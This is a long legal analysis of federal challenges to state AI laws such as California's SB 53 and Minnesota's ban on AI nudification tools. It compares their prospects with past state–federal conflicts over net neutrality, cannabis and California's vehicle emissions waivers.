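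On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the court did not explain why. Judges who suspend a law during an appeal usually think the challenger has some chance of winning, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota. But the judges may only have disagreed with Frank about xAI's delay. In February the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a law on election deepfakes because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, far longer than xAI.

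### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The department filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota case on August 18, which let it comment without becoming a party. Its lawyers cited Trump's executive order and warned that "excessive measures" by states could harm national and economic security. They also pointed out that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part is broader than the federal one and would cover a computer-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

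Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* notes that the department did not ask the judge to block the law, though several headlines described it as backing xAI. A state law is not invalid merely because it goes further than a federal one. Raw Story paraphrases the department as arguing that Minnesota's definition is broader than federal law "allows", but the sentence it quotes only compares the two definitions. To displace the state law, the department would have had to argue that Congress meant the federal definition to be a ceiling.

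The department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law. It joined xAI's case in Colorado as a plaintiff, and in Minnesota it only commented. *United States v. Minnesota*, from the same summer, concerns the state's ban on prediction markets.

### Section 230 and interstate commerce

AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's Minnesota suit. xAI could also have tried Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which companies often use against state internet laws. Section 230 bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else supplied, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge used it to strike down a California law that required large platforms to remove election deepfakes.

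Those platforms hosted other people's posts, but an image generator makes the picture itself. Section 230 does not protect a company that helps create the unlawful material, so the defense would probably fail for Grok. Minnesota has made that less certain. To show that Grok is not speech, its lawyers argued that users create the images and the tool only helps them. They quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 case in which a website won under Section 230 for that reason. xAI would face the opposite difficulty, because describing a model as its own expression, as it did in Colorado, makes it harder to blame users for the results.

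Section 230 does not help developers avoid the main duties of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because safety frameworks and incident reports are the developers' own documents. Neither law punishes a company for publishing what its users say.

xAI did make a Commerce Clause claim in Colorado. It said the act regulated work done entirely outside the state, since xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto and no Colorado offices. After *Ross*, the pork case, this argument is weak where a company sells to the state's residents, but it is not dead. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit kept another Minnesota law on hold, a limit on price increases for generic drugs, because it probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025).

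SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, so a company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to Californians could make the same objection. The leading developers, however, all do business in California, and most have their headquarters there. New York's RAISE Act is more carefully drafted, because it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

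### How the claims would fare against SB 53

The equal protection claim does not apply to SB 53, which does not mention race or sex. The Justice Department had a right to join the Colorado case only because it concerned equal protection. If a developer challenged SB 53 on free speech grounds, the department could file a statement of interest, but it would need the judge's permission or another statute to become a party.

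SB 53 also does not dictate what a developer's model should say. xAI's argument about expression targeted rules that change a model's output, and the Minnesota ban is one. If a developer promised in its framework to make a model refuse questions about nerve agents, California could penalize it for breaking that promise, but the developer would have chosen the restriction itself.

xAI has already lost once on the remaining issue, compelled disclosure. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a description of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. A federal judge declined to block the law, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The decision is encouraging for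 SB 53, but it was only preliminary, and the source of a dataset is a plainer fact than the likelihood that a model will help someone build a weapon.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is a less favorable precedent for California. The state had required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject and act as censors for the state. The reports went only to the government, but that did not change the result. Confidentiality may therefore not be enough to protect SB 53's requirement that large developers send summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services.

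California has a good argument that SB 53 differs from the law in *NetChoice*. The harm in that case came from what children might read or see, so reducing it meant restricting speech. SB 53 mostly addresses harms caused by what people or models do, such as releasing a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers. It also requires a company to report its own findings, in its own words, and lets it redact trade secrets. A developer would object that instructions for making a pathogen are speech too, and that experts disagree about how much a model's help adds to the danger.

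The result is likely to differ from one duty to another:

- Incident reports should survive, because they record specific events such as a theft of model weights.
- The framework should mostly survive too, since it describes what a company does, although a developer could call some of its required topics matters of opinion.
- The public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are the hardest to predict. If a court applied strict scrutiny to them, the state would have to explain why it could not simply collect them in confidence.

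The vagueness claim looks weaker against SB 53 than it did in Colorado. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for deaths and property damage, and because companies write their own frameworks, they would struggle to argue that they don't know what those frameworks require. Words such as "foreseeable" and "materially contribute" leave some room for argument, but courts regularly apply similar terms in negligence cases.

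### Why nobody seems to have sued

No one is known to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court, even though xAI has sued over three other state AI laws in less than a year. The most likely reason is that the companies would gain little from suing. The large developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws, and xAI meets the framework requirement with a document that Bullock considers minimal. A company that sued would also have to publicly explain why it objected to disclosing catastrophic risks.

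Companies may also be waiting for Congress, which could remove the state duties without a trial, but waiting weakens any later request for an emergency order. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act that March. Frank counted a delay of less than three months against xAI. His decision does not bind judges in California or New York, but a developer that asked them for an emergency order now would have to explain its delay.

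## Net neutrality: states act after a federal agency gives up its authority

Several courts have decided whether a federal agency can override state laws on internet service when it does not regulate the subject itself, but no court has decided this for state AI laws. In 2018 the FCC gave up its power to regulate broadband providers as it does telephone companies, and the same order barred states from regulating them that way instead. The states won the main court cases that followed, but California could not enforce its law for more than two years, and New York could not enforce its own for about three and a half.

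### The FCC's 2018 order

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. Under it, a provider may not block or slow the sites and apps its customers choose, or charge those sites for faster delivery.

The FCC's power to impose such rules depends on how it classifies broadband under the Communications Act. Companies that sell a "telecommunications service" are common carriers under Title II, and the FCC can regulate their prices and practices. It has far less power over an "information service". The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 so that it could adopt net neutrality rules, and reversed that decision in 2018. Courts accepted all three decisions because the *Chevron* doctrine required them to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous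 statute. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* points out that one appeals court found two opposite readings reasonable within three years.

The 2018 order repealed the bans on blocking, slowing and paid priority. The FCC kept a rule requiring providers to disclose how they manage their networks, and otherwise relied on competition, antitrust law and the FTC. It also issued a "Preemption Directive", which barred states from imposing any rule that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or anything "more stringent" than the order.

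### Why the directive failed

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order but struck down the directive 2–1. Like the Supreme Court in *Louisiana Public Service Commission*, it began by asking what power Congress had given the agency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Deregulation of Broadband Service* (2019), Congress must either expressly grant the power to preempt or give the agency regulatory authority that the preemption helps it exercise. No statute expressly let the FCC preempt state broadband rules, and the FCC had just ruled that Title II, which would have given it regulatory authority, did not apply.

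As a fallback, the FCC argued that internet traffic crosses state lines so freely that nobody can regulate the part inside a state separately. The court replied that this could extend a power the FCC already had over interstate service, but could not create one. The FCC also argued that Congress had declared in 1996 that the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The court treated this as a statement of policy that delegated no power. It concluded that the FCC could not "categorically abolish all fifty States' statutorily conferred authority to regulate intrastate communications."

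Judge Stephen Williams dissented. He argued that Congress had let the FCC choose whether to regulate broadband as a utility, and that a choice not to regulate means little if any state can reimpose the same rules. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he wrote that the majority was telling the FCC it could deregulate but "just can't give its decision any effect in the real world." Because providers run national networks, he reasoned, they would end up following the strictest state's rules.

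The majority had the better reading of the statute, though Williams was largely right about the practical effect. Elsewhere in the Communications Act, Congress gave the FCC the kind of power he described. If the FCC decides not to apply a provision of the act to a telephone company, state commissions may not enforce that provision either. Congress wrote no similar rule for information services.

### California's law in court

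California passed a net neutrality law, SB 822, in response to the 2018 order. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law* (2022) describes it as essentially the FCC's repealed 2015 rules enacted as state law. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 30, 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. Industry groups filed their own suit within days. That October, California agreed not to enforce the law until the *Mozilla* litigation ended.

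The litigation resumed in 2020. On February 8, 2021, less than three weeks after President Biden took office, the Justice Department withdrew its suit. The industry groups continued their challenge, but on February 23 Judge John Mendez refused to block the law.

The groups lost again at the Ninth Circuit in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). They argued that SB 822 conflicted with the policy behind the 2018 order, but the court held that the FCC could not preempt state law with a policy it had no authority to impose. They also pointed out that the Communications Act forbids treating information services as common carriers. The court read that provision as a limit on the FCC, not on the states. Finally, they claimed that federal law occupied the whole field of interstate communications, but the act leaves room for state regulation in several places.

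This was formally a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the groups could have gone to trial. They asked for a rehearing, failed to get one, and dropped the case in May 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) notes that the decision also binds federal courts in Washington and Oregon, states that also have net neutrality laws.

### New York's price law and the end of the federal rules

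New York went further than California by regulating prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 required providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for $15 a month. A federal judge blocked the law that June, days before it was due to take effect.

The Second Circuit's *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024) reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Alison Nathan wrote that an agency cannot keep states out of an area "where the agency itself lacks regulatory authority". According to StateScoop's *Court rules New York ISPs must offer discounted broadband service*, the court suggested other options for the industry, including asking Congress to give the FCC more power and asking the FCC to reclassify broadband again. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, and New York could enforce the law from mid-January 2025.

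By then the industry's own lawsuit had eliminated one of those options. The FCC had restored the federal net neutrality rules in 2024, and providers challenged them in the Sixth Circuit. The Supreme Court had meanwhile ended *Chevron* deference, so the judges interpreted the statute themselves instead of deferring to the FCC. They held on January 2, 2025 that broadband providers offer only an information service, according to the Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025).

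The Sixth Circuit's 2025 decision freed providers from the federal rules but left the state laws in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported. It also made the state laws harder to preempt. Before the decision, the FCC could have reclassified broadband, regained its Title II powers and used them to override the states. Under the court's reading of the law, the FCC now needs Congress to give it that authority.

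### What the states gained, and how long it took

California's law went unenforced for almost 29 months between Brown's signature and Mendez's ruling, though no judge ever blocked it. The state agreed to wait, which avoided the risk of an early defeat but gave providers most of the benefit of an injunction. New York lost more time because it was under a court order for most of the period.

Once California could enforce SB 822, AT&T and Verizon promptly stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* by the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick (2026). As Williams had predicted, AT&T ended its exemption in other states too, because, it explained, the internet does not stop at state borders.

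California does not appear to have sued any provider under SB 822. Van Schewick, who supports the law, argues that the threat of enforcement is usually enough. The FCC found in 2018 that providers had done almost nothing to harm internet openness since 2010, which suggests another explanation. Both may be partly right, but two large companies did end their existing video exemptions when the law became enforceable. In New York, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in response to the state's price law.

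SB 53 has avoided this kind of delay because nobody challenged it before it took effect. If someone sues now, California's attorney general should be wary of agreeing again to delay enforcement. During a 29-month delay, a frontier developer may release several generations of models with no enforceable duty to publish risk assessments or report incidents.

### Federal money as a way around the courts

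The Trump administration has since used grant conditions to stop states from enforcing net neutrality rules, which the FCC could not do by order. In November 2025, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the BEAD broadband program, added Condition 50 to its grants. A state that takes the money promises not to enforce net neutrality rules, or rules on broadband prices, against any company that receives a share.

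NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) protects a company and its affiliates "anywhere" they provide service in the state, not just where federal money paid for the cables. States must also copy the promise into their contracts with the companies, so each company can enforce it. Van Schewick calculates that the condition would last 14 years in California and that five large providers, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon, would receive about 69 percent of the state's funding. SB 822 would therefore remain law, but California could not enforce it against much of the market.

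When California accepted its grant in November, it sent a letter disputing the terms. The grant would connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Public Knowledge, which opposes the condition, estimates that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*).

California's utilities commission says it cannot waive duties that state law imposes or bind the state's other enforcement authorities. NTIA replied that the award terms are the entire agreement and that the letter does not change them, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). The commission also says it will not sign contracts with providers until the disagreements are resolved, which could delay construction.

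As of early December 2026, there are no federal net neutrality rules, and the state laws remain valid. However, a grant agreement has put in doubt California's right to enforce its law against the largest providers. If agencies demand similar promises under the AI order of December 2025, a state that had signed one could not rely on *Mozilla*, because the obligation would come from the state's own agreement. A state that objects would be wise to sue before signing.

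### Could the FCC or FTC do better against AI laws?

*Mozilla* is a strong precedent against any FCC attempt to displace SB 53, because the FCC has even less authority over AI developers than it had over broadband providers, which it once regulated under Title II.

Classifying chatbots as an information service would not help the FCC preempt state laws, since broadband is an information service too and the FCC still lost. The agency might argue for that classification anyway, and chatbots fit it fairly well, because the Communications Act defines the term to include "generating" and "transforming" information via telecommunications.

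The FCC's broadband disclosure rule gives it a better argument for requiring AI companies to report, because the D.C. Circuit upheld that rule even though broadband was classified as an information service. The court found enough authority in a section of the Communications Act about barriers that keep small businesses out of the market. The FCC could cite the same section for an AI reporting standard, but it would have to connect market entry with catastrophic risk, and judges no longer defer to an agency's strained reading of a statute.

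*Mozilla* does not rule out preemption by the FTC, whose power over deceptive practices covers AI companies. But the decision suggests that the FTC cannot block state laws just because it generally prefers less regulation. Similarly, in 1990 the D.C. Circuit threw out an FTC rule that declared some state restrictions on optometrists unfair, because Congress had given the agency power over people and companies, not over states acting as governments.

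### Where the principle stops protecting states

The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently in 2018, when it held that Minnesota could not regulate Charter's internet telephone service because any state regulation of an information service conflicted with a federal policy of leaving such services alone. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament over Broadband Internet Access Services* calls this approach "preemption via nonregulation". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2019, though Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of nonregulation could count as law under the Supremacy Clause. California, New York and Illinois are outside the Eighth Circuit, but a chatbot company could try the argument against Minnesota.

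Congress can also give an agency the authority that the FCC lacked. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would bar some state laws directly and give the Commerce Department power over frontier developers. If Congress wrote a provision like the one for telephone companies, the department could remove a federal duty and stop states from imposing the same duty.

Even without a new statute, an agency can override a state law that conflicts with rules it has authority to make. The FCC did not defend its directive on that ground in *Mozilla*, and Arnold & Porter's *FCC Internet Deregulation Survives Court Challenge* (2019) stresses that the court left state laws open to such challenges one at a time. AT&T is now suing on this ground, arguing that the FCC's looser rules on retiring old copper telephone lines preempt California's, and the state has asked a judge to dismiss the suit (Neenan, *California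 AG Bonta Asks Judge to Toss AT&T Copper Retirement Suit*, 2026). California cannot simply cite *Mozilla*, because the FCC does have authority over telephone service.

For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is export control, which the Commerce Department has already used against an Anthropic model. If the department lawfully barred a developer from revealing technical details that a state required it to publish, the federal order would override the state requirement. SB 53 largely avoids that conflict by letting developers redact their published documents where federal law requires it.

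## Cannabis: state laws that outlast a federal ban

Selling cannabis for recreational use is a federal crime in every state. Yet 24 states and the District of Columbia no longer punish adults for using it, and nearly all states allow some medical use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The states won the net neutrality cases because the FCC lacked authority, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2005 that the federal government had the authority to ban cannabis. State cannabis laws lasted because the federal government had too few officers to enforce its ban and could not make state police enforce it. Those limits would do little to protect SB 53.

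### Why *Raich* left California's law standing

California voters removed the state's penalties for medical cannabis in 1996. Six years later, federal agents came to Diane Monson's home in Butte County to destroy six plants she grew for her own medical use. The district attorney told the U.S. attorney that seizing them would be "wrong-headed, stupid, and high-handed", according to SCOTUSblog. Local officers gave in after a three-hour standoff, and the agents cut the plants down.

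Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued the federal government. They argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover plants that nobody sold or took out of California. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that home-grown cannabis could easily end up in the national market, so Congress could ban it as part of controlling that market.

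Federal agents could therefore keep seizing plants, but California did not have to start punishing patients again. The state had only stopped imposing its own penalties, without claiming to cancel the federal ban, and a resident could obey both governments by not growing cannabis. The Congressional Research Service's *Medical Marijuana* explains that courts treat the two sets of drug laws as the work of separate sovereigns, each with its own means of enforcement. Similarly, the Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, preempts a state drug law only if there is a "positive conflict" between the two, so that they "cannot consistently stand together".

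Congress could not have ordered California to restore its penalties, because *Printz* and later *Murphy* forbid such orders. In *On the Limits of Supremacy* (2009), the law professor Robert Mikos compares a state's cannabis law with a "state of nature", the situation that would exist if the state had never acted. Congress may push a state back to that situation by preempting what the state has done, but may not force a state out of it. A state that repeals its cannabis ban has returned to the state of nature, so Congress cannot undo the repeal. A state that opened its own cannabis shops would have left the state of nature, and Congress could stop it. Mikos said in Vanderbilt University's *Legalizing a federal crime* (2009) that states can refuse to arrest sellers, "but they can't distribute the drug directly."

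The legal status of state cannabis licenses is disputed. In 2016 Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain of the Ninth Circuit wrote that states "cannot actually authorize" anyone to make or sell cannabis while the federal ban lasts. Blackman (2016) replied in *The Supremacy Clause Does Not Prohibit States From Legalizing Controlled Substances* that this was not quite correct, because a state may legalize a drug under its own law. The two views differ little in practice, since under either one a Colorado license protects its holder from Colorado's police but not from federal agents.

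### Too few federal agents

The states' right to stay out of enforcing the federal ban matters largely because the federal government cannot enforce the ban alone. Mikos argued that the government has "too few law enforcement agents to handle the large number of potential ...", so the risk of a federal penalty deters few people. Young quotes that passage in *Modern-day nullification* and adds that federal agents made 7,276 cannabis arrests in 2007, less than 1 percent of the national total.

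More recent numbers are similar. State and local police made at least 204,036 cannabis arrests in 2024, according to FBI data in NORML's *FBI* (2025). NORML's *DEA Seizes Over Five Million Cannabis Plants in 2024* (2025) reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and its partners made nearly 6,000 that year under the agency's program for destroying cannabis crops. (NORML campaigns for legalization, but both figures come from the government.) State and local police therefore made roughly 97 percent of the arrests. Their real share could be higher, because the DEA's partners in that program include local police and the FBI's total leaves out agencies that did not report.

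The DEA had about 4,400 agents in the early 2010s, or one for every 3,000 regular cannabis users, according to Brookings' *Marijuana Policy and Presidential Leadership* (2016). Colorado and Washington alone had about four times as many state and local officers. The DEA also has more urgent work than cannabis. It made 25,110 arrests for all drugs in the 2023 budget year, most often for methamphetamine and then for opioids such as fentanyl, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2023*. State and local police made about eight times that many arrests for cannabis alone in 2024.

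Most cannabis enforcement stops when a state withdraws its police. States that had legalized recreational use reported 22,357 cannabis arrests in 2025, while the others, with a smaller total population, reported 186,581, according to a report quoted by Law360. Federal prosecutors did not make up the difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026) shows that federal courts sentenced 3,381 people for cannabis trafficking in fiscal year 2016 and 383 in 2025. The number of people sentenced for all federal drug trafficking fell by 16 percent over the same period.

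### Memos, money and a lawsuit between states

Federal officials at first tried to stop medical cannabis. Under President George W. Bush, the DEA carried out nearly 200 raids on dispensaries in California alone and threatened to seize the property of landlords who rented to them (Mikos 2011, *A Critical Appraisal of the Department of Justice's New Approach*). The raids closed individual shops but did not end the trade.

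In 2009, the Obama administration told federal prosecutors to leave alone medical cannabis users and suppliers who clearly complied with state law. After Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to legalize recreational use, Deputy Attorney General James Cole extended this approach in a memorandum dated August 29, 2013. The Cole memorandum listed eight federal priorities, such as keeping cannabis away from children, criminal gangs and states that still banned it. If a state regulated its market strictly enough to protect those priorities, federal prosecutors would generally leave enforcement to the state.

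Mikos had already pointed out in 2011 that such policies created no legal rights, so a defendant could not cite one of them to have a case dismissed, and that a later attorney general could withdraw them. Jeff Sessions did so on January 4, 2018, three days after California's first recreational shops opened, and left each U.S. attorney to decide which cases to bring.

Prosecutions did not surge, and most U.S. attorneys carried on much as before. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican who had opposed legalization in 2012, blocked Justice Department nominees until President Trump assured him in April that the federal government would not interfere with Colorado's industry. The number of federal sentences kept falling, which suggests that the shortage of agents and the states' political support protected the industry more than Cole's memo had.

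Medical programs also have protection from Congress. In every budget since 2015, a rider (a condition attached to a spending bill) has barred the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the rider bars the department from prosecuting people who fully comply with those laws. But Congress must renew the rider with each budget, and the court warned that if Congress restored the money, prosecutors could charge people for acts committed while the rider was in force.

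The rider does not cover recreational sales. Kreit (2025), who directs a university center on addiction law, writes that nothing in federal law protects state-licensed recreational businesses or their customers from prosecution.

Nebraska and Oklahoma sued neighboring Colorado directly in the Supreme Court in December 2014, after federal officials would not challenge its system of licensing and regulating cannabis sellers. The two states asked the justices to strike down the system, complaining that cannabis from Colorado was crossing their borders and burdening their police and courts. The Obama administration advised against hearing the case, and the Court refused in March 2016 without giving a reason, with Justices Thomas and Alito dissenting. The refusal left Colorado's system in place but did not decide whether it was lawful.

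The two states might have regretted winning, because they could not have forced Colorado to make cannabis a state crime again. A victory would have removed the licenses, the inspections and perhaps the taxes, but left the drug legal under state law. For the same reason, Brookings said a successful federal suit against Colorado or Washington would be "a Pyrrhic victory".

### Where federal rescheduling stands

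The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use. The Biden administration proposed moving it to Schedule III in May 2024, and Trump told the attorney general in December 2025 to finish the rescheduling quickly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025).

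So far the government has moved only some cannabis to Schedule III, and recreational cannabis remains in Schedule I. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that Schedule III now included cannabis drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration and cannabis covered by a state medical license. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche skipped the usual procedure by relying on a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require.

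A separate hearing on moving all cannabis to Schedule III began on June 29. The DEA had filed its closing brief by November 9 (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*), but the government had apparently not made a final decision by early December. Even full rescheduling would not legalize recreational sales, because people may use Schedule III drugs only for medical purposes.

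State-licensed medical cannabis businesses must now register with the DEA to operate lawfully under the federal drug statute. The agency had approved more than 900 applicants in seven states by late October. It had also rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C., according to *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026). On November 23, a Pennsylvania company filed the third lawsuit against the restrictions the DEA has attached to registration.

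These restrictions may trouble state programs more than the old ban did. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, complains that rules suited to pharmaceutical drugs are "tearing through state medical cannabis markets". Jackson writes for the industry, and the rules are only months old, but the concern is reasonable. A business that wants federal registration has to meet federal conditions, whereas for years it could ignore a ban that hardly anyone enforced. The federal government still needs the states, though. Schauer (2026), writing for an association of state cannabis regulators in *DEA Should Coordinate With State Officials*, argues that rescheduling will succeed only with the help of state regulatory systems.

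### What the conflict still costs

Banks are wary of cannabis businesses because anyone who knowingly handles the proceeds of a drug crime risks prosecution for money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In 2014, the Treasury told banks how they could serve state-licensed cannabis businesses by monitoring them and regularly filing reports. Some banks do this, but many prefer to avoid the trouble, so cannabis companies struggle to borrow.

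Section 280E of the tax code bars businesses that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs from deducting their ordinary expenses. Suppose a recreational cannabis shop buys stock for $600,000, sells it for $1 million, and spends $300,000 on rent and wages. Its profit is $100,000, on which a corporation would normally owe $21,000 in federal tax. Under section 280E, the shop can subtract the cost of its stock but not its rent or wages, so it pays tax on $400,000 and owes $84,000. The April order lifted this restriction for state-licensed medical sales. A shop that sells both medical and recreational cannabis still can't deduct the expenses of its recreational sales.

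The conflict between state and federal law also harms users, who can lose a job, federal housing assistance, the right to own a gun or, if they are not citizens, a visa. States have tried to protect them from some of these losses, with mixed results.

In *Emerald Steel Fabricators v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (2010), an Oregon company had fired a worker soon after he told his supervisor that he used medical cannabis. State officials decided that the company should have accommodated his disability, but the Oregon Supreme Court disagreed. It held that federal law preempted the part of the state's medical cannabis act that authorized use. The worker's use was therefore illegal, and Oregon's disability law did not protect people who were using drugs illegally. The court left in place the act's separate exemption from state criminal penalties, so the state still could not prosecute him for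 that use.

Maine's highest court reached a similar result in 2018, holding that federal law preempted a state order requiring a paper company to pay for an injured worker's medical cannabis. The court reasoned that paying would have made the company an accomplice to a federal crime. Other courts have been more favorable to workers. In 2017, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that a worker fired over medical cannabis could sue for disability discrimination.

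Oregon and Maine lost when they went beyond lifting their own penalties and imposed a duty on a private company. State AI safety laws consist almost entirely of such duties. But no federal statute yet conflicts with SB 53, as one did with the cannabis duties.

### Permitting and requiring

Cannabis states permit what federal law forbids, whereas California requires AI developers to do things that federal law leaves optional. This difference matters under Mikos's test because, if California had never acted, no state law would make a developer publish a safety framework or report the theft of a model's weights. Congress could return California to that position with a valid preemption statute without violating the anti-commandeering rule. *On the Limits of Federal Supremacy* (Mikos, 2012) confines its argument to permissive state laws that face restrictive federal ones.

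Opponents of a state AI law also have much more reason to sue than opponents of legal cannabis did. Striking down Colorado's regulations would have left cannabis legal under state law, but striking down SB 53 would free developers from its duties, which is what a challenger would want.

They would also need no federal agents. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so a judge could end that enforcement with an order to one office. An appeals court suspended Minnesota's ban on nudification tools in a single sentence. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal injunction normally protects only the parties who sued, but that limit would do little to preserve California's enforcement, because the penalties apply to a handful of companies and a trade association could sue for most of them at once.

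A shortage of enforcers weakened the federal ban on cannabis. With AI, a shortage hurts the states instead, because they are the ones enforcing the law. They need the staff and expertise to check on companies that know far more about their own models than the states do.

The anti-commandeering rule would be more useful to a state that wanted less AI regulation than Congress did. If Congress banned the training of certain models, Texas could refuse to help enforce the ban. But Texas could not expect to repeat Colorado's success, because federal officials could probably enforce the ban without local police. There are few frontier developers, and they depend on enormous data centers that are hard to hide.

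### Friends of the state laws, and a tolerance that can end

Two parts of the cannabis story apply to AI. The first is that a state law becomes harder to remove as more people depend on it. Thirteen states had medical cannabis laws in 2009, with perhaps 400,000 patients. One industry estimate valued the state-legal market at $13.2 billion by 2022. Businesses had invested in licenses and buildings, states relied on the taxes, and a Republican senator who had opposed legalization was willing to fight his own party's attorney general over it.

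Federal tolerance helped state regulation of cannabis grow. Mikos observed in 2009 that some states avoided keeping records of patients and suppliers because federal agents could use the records to find them. Mikos predicted that states would supervise the trade more closely if the threat of prosecution eased. By 2013, Colorado had more than seventy pages of rules on distributing medical cannabis alone, according to Mikos's *Preemption Under the Controlled Substances Act* (2013).

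State AI safety laws have a weaker base of support than state cannabis laws. A licensed cannabis shop depends on state law for its only legal market. OpenAI would do fine without SB 53 and would have less paperwork, so it could withdraw its endorsement of the state laws far more easily than a shop could give up that market. The auditors whom Illinois will require from 2028 would have a stronger interest in keeping its law, as would the employees protected by the whistleblower provisions, but both groups are small. For the next few years, state AI laws will probably depend more on voters who worry about AI than on people who earn a living from the rules.

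The second is that a new administration can withdraw federal tolerance. Sessions canceled Cole's policy with a one-page memo. Cannabis sellers survived because the threat behind the memo was weak, but state AI laws might be more vulnerable, since a lawsuit against them needs only a few lawyers and a good argument. Young warned in 2015 that cannabis had benefited from unusually favorable conditions, including public support and a president sympathetic to legalization, and that several of these would not carry over well to other disputes.

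The current administration is hostile to SB 53, and its AI Litigation Task Force could still sue over the law. A later president could disband the task force, much as the Justice Department dropped its net neutrality suit against California soon after Biden took office.

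## Vehicle emissions: a state exemption that Washington can grant and withdraw

California's emission rules for new vehicles have had firmer protection than cannabis sellers, who relied on federal officials choosing not to enforce a ban. Congress created an exemption for California in 1967 and kept it in the Clean Air Act. The act forbids states to set their own standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive that prohibition for California on request unless it finds one of three specific faults. EPA has granted more than 75 of these waivers. In 2025 Congress canceled three of them in about six weeks.

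### One ban, one exemption, two standards

Section 209(a) of the act, an express preemption clause, bars every state from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles." Section 209(b) provides the waiver, but only for states that had adopted their own standards, other than rules on crankcase fumes, before March 30, 1966, and California was the only one. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that Congress treated the state differently because it had shown "compelling and extraordinary circumstances". Its smog was unusually bad, and it had started regulating vehicle pollution before the federal government did.

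California must first decide that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. EPA then has to grant the waiver unless it finds that:

- California's decision about protectiveness was arbitrary and capricious
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions"
- the standards or their enforcement procedures are inconsistent with section 202(a), which governs EPA's own vehicle standards and requires it to give carmakers enough time to comply

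Because California's standards are judged "taken together", the state has been able since 1977 to accept a looser limit on one pollutant in exchange for a tighter limit on another. Opponents of a waiver must prove that EPA should refuse it.

Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states with air quality problems adopt California's standards. Their rules must be identical to California's, and both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. A state may not do anything that would force a carmaker to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and the California versions. If New York wants a limit stricter than California's, it has to persuade California to adopt it first.

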